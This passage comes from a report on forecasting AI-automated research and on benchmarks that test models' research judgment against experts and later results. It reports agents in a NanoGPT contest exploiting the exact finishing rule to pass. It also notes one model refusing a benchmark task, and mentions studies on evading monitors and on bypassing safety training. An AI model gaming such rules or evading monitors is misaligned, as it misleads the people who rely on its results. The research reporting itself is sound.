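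Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup after models had improved by 16 points, which is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point if spread evenly. The 9% is an upper limit because Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported speedup very likely too high. The gain appears to be rising, so this estimate for the past two years doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

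The threshold is uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it.

Taste appears in this work only as a possible bottleneck. If AI could do everything in research except the parts that need taste, further gains in capability would have less effect on discovery. Cunningham and colleagues leave a model of taste to future work. They don't directly say why, but they argue that nobody understands well how AI and people combine to produce research. They also argue that the condition depends only on the overall effect of AI's capabilities, which researchers may be able to measure without a full theory.

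That is reasonable for judging whether progress is self-sustaining now, but it isn't enough for a forecast, because the effect could weaken once AI has finished the parts of research it does best. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two parts of model training that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI reduced one part's computing needs to almost nothing and left the other unchanged, total efficiency would only double, and then progress would stall. They expect AI to help more where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, than where they are hard to check, as in designing a new architecture. The sparse-attention project is closer to the second case.

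The condition doesn't produce a date, and it has the same limits as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If training on gradable tasks raised a model's score without making it more useful for research, each additional point would correspond to a smaller gain in research productivity.

### Asking people for a date

Forecasters can also survey people instead of extending a benchmark trend. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation.

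These dates don't contradict an Automated Coder in 2028. Replacing the programmers at one AI company is a much narrower achievement than outperforming people at every task, and a Superhuman AI Researcher might be no better than a person at law or teaching. A better comparison for the 2047 date is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which covers nearly all cognitive work. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was less than two and a half years away. Part of the gap of almost two decades could exist because the academics answered three years earlier, "every possible task" would include physical work, and Kokotajlo assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. But the gap probably also reflects a real disagreement about how far and how fast progress in AI research would carry over to other work.

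Asking people for dates avoids the choice of H\*, and respondents can account for judgment, teamwork or anything else that benchmarks omit, but their reasoning is harder to check. Small changes in the question can also have large effects. The survey's two milestones sound similar, yet their median dates are 69 years apart. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability would reach a given level.

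Other forecasting questions are more directly about AI research. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Cunningham and colleagues also quote Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

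## Tests of judgment against expert opinion and later results

Forecasters have had to guess how good AI's research taste is, partly because the obvious way to grade a research decision is to carry it out. If a model recommends one sparse-attention project over another, testing its advice could take months of work on both. To avoid that work, researchers have either compared the model's choice with experts' preferences or hidden the results of finished projects and asked the model to predict them.

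| | Expert preference | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | One or two research proposals | Descriptions of finished work, without the results |
| What it answers | Which proposal is better, or whether a plan is sound | Which idea worked better or earned more citations |
| What counts as correct | The experts' answer | The published outcome |
| What can go wrong | Experts may disagree, or agree and be wrong | The model may remember the outcome, or the outcome may be a poor measure of merit |

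### Agreement with AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert preferences to test judgment about AI safety research. Much of that research concerns risks from future AI systems, so there is often no result to check a proposal against.

Claude Opus 4.6 started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each one, it wrote a question that might have prompted the proposal, and it then wrote new proposals in answer to such questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks by an AI model that a company's safety tests have never covered. One of the new proposals was to measure whether a model gets better at evading its monitors after seeing records of how they behave. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

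Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, four to a question. They scored each one from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, they agreed with researchers outside their pair 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the recorded disagreements by cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality,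 and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion, and they used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they compared the correct answers with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Those scores showed a clear preference in 85 pairs and matched the correct answer in 77% of them.

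The models read the researchers' scoring guide and predicted which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researcher had scored higher. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The test predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

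The human figure is also uncertain, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and four proposals appear ten times each. Without the pairs that contain those four proposals, estimated human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5's score rises to 62%, which halves the gap between them.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Fable 5's choices matched the researchers' on 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Under the scoring guide, raters should judge a proposal's content, whether or not it answers the question closely, but the models' explanations were often based on how well it answered the question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, although only 18 pairs had proposals that answered the same question.

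Other errors look more like a difference in taste. Baig and colleagues separately asked Fable 5 which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Its importance ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with its own preferences but only 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Its novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with its own preferences and 0.36 with the researchers'. So the model had some idea which proposals were novel, but it gave novelty little weight in its own choices, while the researchers seemed to value it.

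### Ten minutes per proposal

The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in pairs for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that Fable 5 couldn't form one either because it did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. If so, the scores reflect first impressions, and the gap could widen or close with more time.

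Fable 5's results give this objection some support. Its score rose from 48% at a low reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, though no other model improved as consistently. In a related comparison, researchers chose without discussion between longer proposals by people and by models. Agreement was again about 50%, and Baig and colleagues similarly concluded that the reviewers had needed more time and a discussion.

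Another reader pointed out that the researchers beat chance only after talking to each other, while the models answered without any discussion. One of the benchmark's developers replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted debate, but agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Nobody has yet tested whether a debate among several copies of a model would raise its score.

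Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial from December 2025, in which they entered two model-written proposals, picked from a batch of 40, in the first round of selection for the fellowship. The selectors, who didn't know that a model had written them, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Baig and colleagues attribute such results partly to models' ability to write good proposals and partly to the limitations of quick reviews.

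### Approving unsound plans

A test like TASTE can't show whether a model approves too many proposals, because the model must pick one of two even if it would approve both. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge one plan at a time. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 plans sound and 458 unsound, and left out papers with scores in between. Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

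On average, the models approved 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. A research team that used them as a filter would approve about 927 plans, 37% of them unsound. That is only slightly better than the full set, where 42% are unsound.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong. The models approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also just 36% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. The instruction mostly made the models less likely to approve any plan, and did little to improve their ability to tell good plans from bad.

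The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so disappointing results could have influenced their soundness scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models received. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so there is no estimate of how often a second expert would have agreed.

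The models could recognize obvious errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Real plans usually have subtler faults. In the sparse-attention project, for example, a plan might use sensible test documents but compare the new method with a badly tuned ordinary model.

### Predicting citations and awards

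TastyBench, from December 2025, tested whether models could recognize influential work. It used citation counts, which are free and exist for millions of papers, instead of expensive expert labels. Its developers ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how many citations a month each gained in its first 15 months. A model read short descriptions of the papers' core ideas, two at a time, and chose one from each pair. These choices produced a second ranking, and the model's score was the correlation between the two rankings.

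Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 performed about equally poorly, whether the instructions asked which project to pursue or which would gain citations faster. Longer summaries didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it read each paper's full introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. The developers concluded that the models didn't have superhuman taste. They wouldn't say the models' taste was worse than human, because they had no human score for comparison and considered citations a flawed measure.

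Tests of this kind are vulnerable to leakage, where the answer is already in the model's training data. If that data includes later papers praising a method, the model can pick the method from memory. The usual protection is to test only on outcomes that postdate the training data.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, built their benchmark around this precaution. A model works without internet access and gets a collection of language-processing papers from 2021 to 2024, with their citation counts or awards. It then predicts either which of four papers from 2025 will have the most citations or which of four levels of award recognition a paper will receive at its conference. On the award task, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 34%.

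Ye and colleagues also gave the models award questions about older papers, whose outcomes they might have memorized. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47% on the old papers and 30% on the new ones, which is consistent with leakage. But seven of the 11 models did better on the new papers. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't show how much any model relied on memory.

Avoiding leakage also leaves less time for outcomes to appear. In November 2025, Ye and colleagues counted citations for papers published earlier that year, too soon for most to have had much influence. Waiting five years would give a better measure of influence, but by then new models would have been trained on those outcomes.

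Even with a long wait, citations are a poor measure of merit. Papers on fashionable topics or by well-known researchers get more of them, and the models in *Proof of Time* could see the researchers' names. Important work can also take years to attract attention. If a company invents a better form of sparse attention and keeps it secret, nobody cites it. This matters for forecasts of automated AI research because they concern decisions that leading AI companies make about their own unpublished work.

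Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tested the ideas that models come up with. A language model wrote 200 research ideas, half of them after retrieving papers from before June 2023. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. An idea's score came from its best match:

score = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citations are scaled from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited, and venue is 1 for a paper at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea with no close match scores 0. The ideas written with retrieval averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, but a second language model gave the two groups almost the same ratings for overall quality. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those that the second model rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29.

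Jiang suggests that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. One proposal for a broad game-theoretic framework got 8 out of 10 from the model judge but matched no later paper. But the scoring method, which Jiang acknowledges is biased toward conformity, would produce some negative correlation even if the judge were right, because an idea nobody else has had can't match a published paper. The score also rewards modest success. The median for ideas written with retrieval was 0.403, almost exactly what a rarely cited paper at a top conference would get.

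The model that wrote the ideas may also have been trained on some of the papers that Jiang treated as future research, since its training data extended to December 2023.

### Predicting which idea works better

Experimental results are a closer measure of an idea's merit than citations. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. A model reads the goal and a description of both methods, then predicts which one won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one method published after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model.

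Standard models, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it consult papers from before the cutoff. Its accuracy rose to 77%.

They also compared this system with 25 researchers on 45 harder pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. The difference is seven pairs, so it is weak evidence that the system is better than specialists. The specialists' score does suggest that they find these predictions very hard, at least from a short description.

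Researchers tend to publish new methods that beat old ones, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it much either. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, where leakage was impossible, it chose correctly 21 times (63.6%). That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

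*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single chip. It chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Their main test kept training and test ideas separate but didn't split them by date, so it protects less against leakage than the test by Wen and colleagues.

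Such accuracy could reduce the number of experiments a team needs to run. Suppose exactly one of two ideas works and a team tries them one at a time. If it chooses at random, it needs 1.5 experiments on average to find the one that works. If it picks the right idea first 77% of the time, it needs 1.23, or 18% fewer. The reduction could be larger with a long list of candidates, but it would be smaller if accuracy on new ideas is closer to 64%.

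Both results also weaken the assumption that benchmarks can't capture judgment. When thousands of past decisions have measurable outcomes, companies can train models on them much as they do on coding tasks. But in these tests people had already chosen the goal and the benchmarks, so the models used only part of experimental taste and didn't have to select problems. Nobody knows how well the ability to predict benchmark winners carries over to questions like those in TASTE, where there is no score to predict.

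### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Two linked studies tested whether experts' opinions of a proposal predict how the project turns out. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas from experts and a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

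In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, chosen at random within topics they preferred. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper, which four or five new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

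| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas, although the final difference wasn't statistically significant. Researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the model's ideas, which may have lowered those ideas' scores a little, but reviewers rated the code in both groups equally good. The model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are.

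For most measures, scores for the proposals were only weakly correlated with scores for the finished projects, so experts who read a proposal could tell little about how reviewers would rate the completed work. The novelty scores of the model's ideas fell by one point, even though the central methods hadn't changed. A well-written proposal may seem original and likely to work before someone has chosen a dataset, built a fair comparison and reported the results.

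The same problem limits what any score on TASTE can mean. A model that matched the researchers every time would have learned what experienced people like in a proposal and could be a useful stand-in for their feedback, but it might still recommend projects that fail. Likewise, Fable 5's 60% shows that its choices often differ from the researchers', but not that the projects it picks would turn out worse.

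To find out, someone would have to carry out both the proposals researchers preferred and the ones they rejected. The fellowship assigns two people to each project for four months, so completing all 50 proposals in the benchmark would take about 33 person-years.

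## Tests that run the experiments a model chooses

Experiments that fit on one AI chip take hours instead of months, and a coding agent can run them. Two tests published in October 2026 use such experiments to check models' choices against results. TasteVal gives the model a problem and measures how efficiently its experiments lead to a good solution. rTaste gives the model a new research paper and lets it choose the question as well as the experiments.

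### Separating taste from coding

In most research benchmarks, a model can fail because it chose poor experiments or because it wrote poor code. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to separate these causes. The model being tested plans the experiments and interprets the results but can't write or run experimental code. It describes each experiment in plain language to a second agent, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and sends back a report. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

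Two other AI monitors keep the roles separate. One rejects descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the coding agent suggests what to try next.

The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The goal is to choose training data for a small language model that will be tested in nine languages. The researcher may pick 500 million tokens (pieces of text) from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally toward the score. The sample first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, so each Zulu page has to appear more than four times. If the Zulu score is poor, the cause could be the repetition or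 the quality of the pages, and a good second experiment would help tell which.

An attempt ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time, or after 120 hours in total. The model's thinking and reading don't count toward the 40 hours. The model sees a score after each experiment, but its final result is measured on separate test data, and it never sees those scores.

The 24 experts worked under the same limits and used the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the human standard. Each model's figure is an average over six attempts per task, which puts the models at a disadvantage against the best human attempt. But with only three experts per task on average, the human standard is probably well below what the best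 person in the field could do.

### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as something that reduces the computing experiments need. The compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed to reach it. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker attempt's final score.

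If the expert reaches a final score after the full 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead ends below the expert, who passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A model much weaker or stronger than the experts is first compared with another model, and the result is then converted.

The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of time. It is set to 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the expert's solution, so a model that improves on the weak solution 1.5 times as much as the expert did has a multiplier of 1.5.

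| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
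| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above the human standard. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, though leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so it might do even better with a budget closer to the human one.

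A compute multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 could match in about 17 hours the result that the expert reached in 40 hours on the same chip. It doesn't mean that a company could manage with fewer than half as many chips, because each attempt ran one experiment at a time. A larger cluster would allow more experiments in each round but wouldn't add rounds in which to learn from the results.

### How both trends can hold

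The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant change of pace.

Both trends can hold because progress on a research problem usually slows as the easier improvements run out. Take an invented expert who scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, and four successive models that each work for 40 hours:

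| Model | Final score | Comparison with the expert | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | Expert needed 10 hours for 0.8 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Second | 0.9 | Expert needed 20 hours for 0.9 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| Third | 1.0 | Both needed 40 hours for 1.0 | 40/40 = 1 |
| Fourth | 1.1 | Model needed 20 hours for 1.0 | 40/20 = 2 |

Between the first model and the fourth, the final score rises by 38% while the compute multiplier grows eightfold. The real figures from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 are similar, with the performance multiplier rising by 63% and the compute multiplier growing about eightfold.

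The same effect could explain part of the sudden acceleration. Early in an attempt, an expert may climb from 0.2 to 0.4 within an hour, so a model that doubles its final score from 0.2 to 0.4 has matched only one more hour of the expert's work. Near the expert's final score, a much smaller gain takes the expert many hours. Steady growth in final scores could therefore appear as accelerating growth in the compute multiplier once models got close to the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test this explanation. The most likely date for a change in the trend in final scores was again December 2025, so those scores may also have accelerated, with eight tasks being too few to detect it.

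The fast trend covers less than a year. Typical doubling times stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their statistical choices, but they used the same tasks and experts each time. The compute multiplier is more convenient for forecasters because taste is also a multiplier on the value of experiments in the AI Futures Model. The performance multiplier is a useful check on the compute multiplier. With the same 40 hours, the best model's final results were only about 14% better than the best expert's.

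### When the score is hidden

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much models depend on TasteVal's clear measure of progress. They made versions of four tasks in which the model knew that a final score existed but not how it worked, and received no scores along the way. The compute multiplier fell by roughly half for both Claude Opus 5.0 (from 1.12 to 0.54) and the older Opus 4.5 (from 0.14 to 0.057), though neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks.

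The two models lost a similar proportion, so the results gave no sign that ability grows more slowly when the score is hidden. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on messier software tasks, where models performed worse but showed no detectable difference in how fast they improved. But two models can't establish a trend, and the intervals are wide enough to allow for a large difference. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models in one respect, because the experts' results still come from the versions with a visible score.

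Without a score, both models built their own test sets in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that part often predicted the final score poorly. Making a substitute for a missing measure is part of research taste, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

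Models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same training run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas experts usually changed one thing at a time. These habits did little harm in TasteVal, whose scores have little random variation. They could do a lot of harm in the sparse-attention project, where a drop on one test might be due to chance.

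Experts proposed about twice as many experiments as the leading models, roughly 49 per attempt compared with 24. Models can partly replace experiments with thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its compute multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. The model also began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment.

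In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use chip time on it, so better predictions should raise the compute multiplier.

### Shallow and deep improvements

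Jaffe and Sherburn also asked whether the winning solutions contained new ideas. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final solutions produced by models into four classes. Tuned solutions follow a known recipe with adjusted settings, composed ones combine known parts, and modified ones change the structure of at least one part. Invented solutions have a structural component that doesn't exist in the literature. Fable 5.0 found no invented solutions, even among about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts.

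The experts didn't invent anything either (their solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified), so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. A researcher can win at TasteVal without inventing anything, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little to make invention worthwhile.

Progress based on known ideas may eventually run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are improvements to a piece of software that nobody has found yet, and their formula gives the share that remains:

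remaining = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach. H and A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it can't reduce the share beyond the agent's reach.

Suppose half of the improvements are within reach (λ = 0.5) and the agent finds those three times as fast per dollar as people do (h = 1 and a = 3). With budgets in arbitrary units, the formula gives:

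| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 18% |
| 1 | 48% | 63% |
| 2 | 50% | 86% |

The agent does better than a person on a small budget and worse on a large one. Doubling its budget from 1 to 2, which is like running it twice, adds only about two percentage points, so two agents that each match a person aren't as good as two people. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve well-optimized software as much as a professional would in a week to a month before it got stuck. Each stronger model would then bring a burst of improvements followed by another plateau.

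Any improvement an agent can find counts as a low apple, so the formula can't be used to identify low apples in advance. Testing the idea requires a separate way of judging how deep an improvement is. METR (2026) supplied one in April with a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

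The study graded each record as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. Upgrading a software library was shallow, while the breakthrough grade went to Muon, a new training algorithm that makers of much larger models later adopted. Shallow and moderate steps together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper steps added a further factor of about 1.5. Easy improvements can therefore add up to a lot, but some were easy only because other people had already done the hard part. For example, one contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a sophisticated, newly released library for attention.

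The contest's official history credits four records jointly to AI systems and people. METR graded all four as shallow to moderate, but recent human records picked at random would look much the same, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people do. Nobody has reported how many attempts failed. In one of the four, an AI system discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months.

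### How much an agent's improvements are worth

In July, METR (2026) ran agents on the same contest and expressed their progress as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. An agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by a language model.

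Six models started from the 78th record with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, which is as much as one or two typical human contributions.

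The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people need $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The estimate also leaves out much of the time people spend thinking. One contestant told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and another put the thinking time at about 500 hours over a year.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best models' changes, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which changed a few settings. It also found a better way of loading the training data, which the maintainer liked most. Other changes exploited the exact rule for finishing, for example by stopping as soon as a single measurement reached the target. Even many of the acceptable changes would be less useful for training other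 models.

These results look much weaker than those from TasteVal, where Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts. The division of labor in TasteVal doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Opus 4.8 did about equally well there when it wrote its own code. One possible explanation, based on the apple-picking model, is that TasteVal's problems were new, so many easy improvements remained, whereas contestants had been looking for improvements to NanoGPT for almost two years. A company's main training software is probably more like NanoGPT in this respect.

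TasteVal doesn't support one part of the apple-picking model, the prediction that people overtake agents on larger budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that more chip time would have put the experts ahead of the best models. On the four tasks for which they compared costs, Opus 5.5 did better than people at every budget they observed, so it had no expenditure horizon. Opus 5.5 may be able to find harder improvements than the models in the NanoGPT test could, or 40 hours may be too short for the experts' deeper ideas to produce results.

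Both tests have a clear score and quick feedback, so they reward trying many modest changes and keeping those that work. Such work is valuable, since it produced most of the speedup in NanoGPT. The contest scored an idea like Muon only by its 21% cut in training time, though Muon's use in much larger models made it far more valuable.

### Choosing the question as well

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models some freedom to choose the problem. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing and the papers' code, but no suggested question. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. Every model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies.

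In each proposal, the model specified what result would count as success, such as a difference of more than 5 percentage points. The model then estimated each experiment's chance of success and ranked all five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate AI agent tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, on one chip in at most 45 minutes. It completed 412 of the 415.

Two AI judges first searched for similar published work. Three AI auditors later judged whether each experiment had followed its plan, whether its evidence was valid and how valuable it was. By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Since the papers were only weeks old, "new" often meant only that nobody had yet published the obvious next step. AI reviewers considered 73 of the 194 non-obvious and said they went beyond the original paper, which is about 18% of everything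 the models proposed.

The models tended to have the same ideas. About 44% of their experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the papers alone. One paper described a faster way to generate text and argued that it gave correct results. All four of the larger models, both alone and in teams, first proposed the same check of that argument.

A model's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among five. But ranking did only 3 percentage points better than choosing the experiment the model had written first, with an interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better. In nearly half of cases, the top-ranked experiment was also the one written first. Models usually wrote their most obvious ideas first and then ranked them in much the same order, so Kanke found no good evidence that ranking added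 anything.

Forecasts showed a similar pattern. The models predicted success better than always guessing the average success rate would. But a fresh copy of the same model did about equally well after reading only the paper and the five proposals, without the code, the literature search or the reasoning behind the proposals. This may be partly because each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out.

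Success rates alone would be a misleading measure of taste. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious, but only 25% of their sound experiments met the stated condition for success, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models usually required the result to clear the threshold even after allowing for random error. The reviewers also found useful evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold.

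### Can AI auditors recognize good experiments?

The main weakness of rTaste is that no person checked any of these judgments. Two of the three auditors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the models that proposed and carried out the experiments. They weren't shown which model had proposed what, but similar models may share preferences.

Kanke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between pairs of auditors, kappa was 0.56 to 0.69 on an experiment's value, which is moderately good, but only 0.09 to 0.32 on whether the experiment had followed its plan. Between the two novelty judges, it was 0.27. In a check on one of the seven papers, another model inserted a fault into each of ten completed experiments. The auditors caught eight of the faults and raised no false alarms on the originals. This shows that they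 can detect some definite errors, but it is little evidence of whether they can recognize a valuable question.

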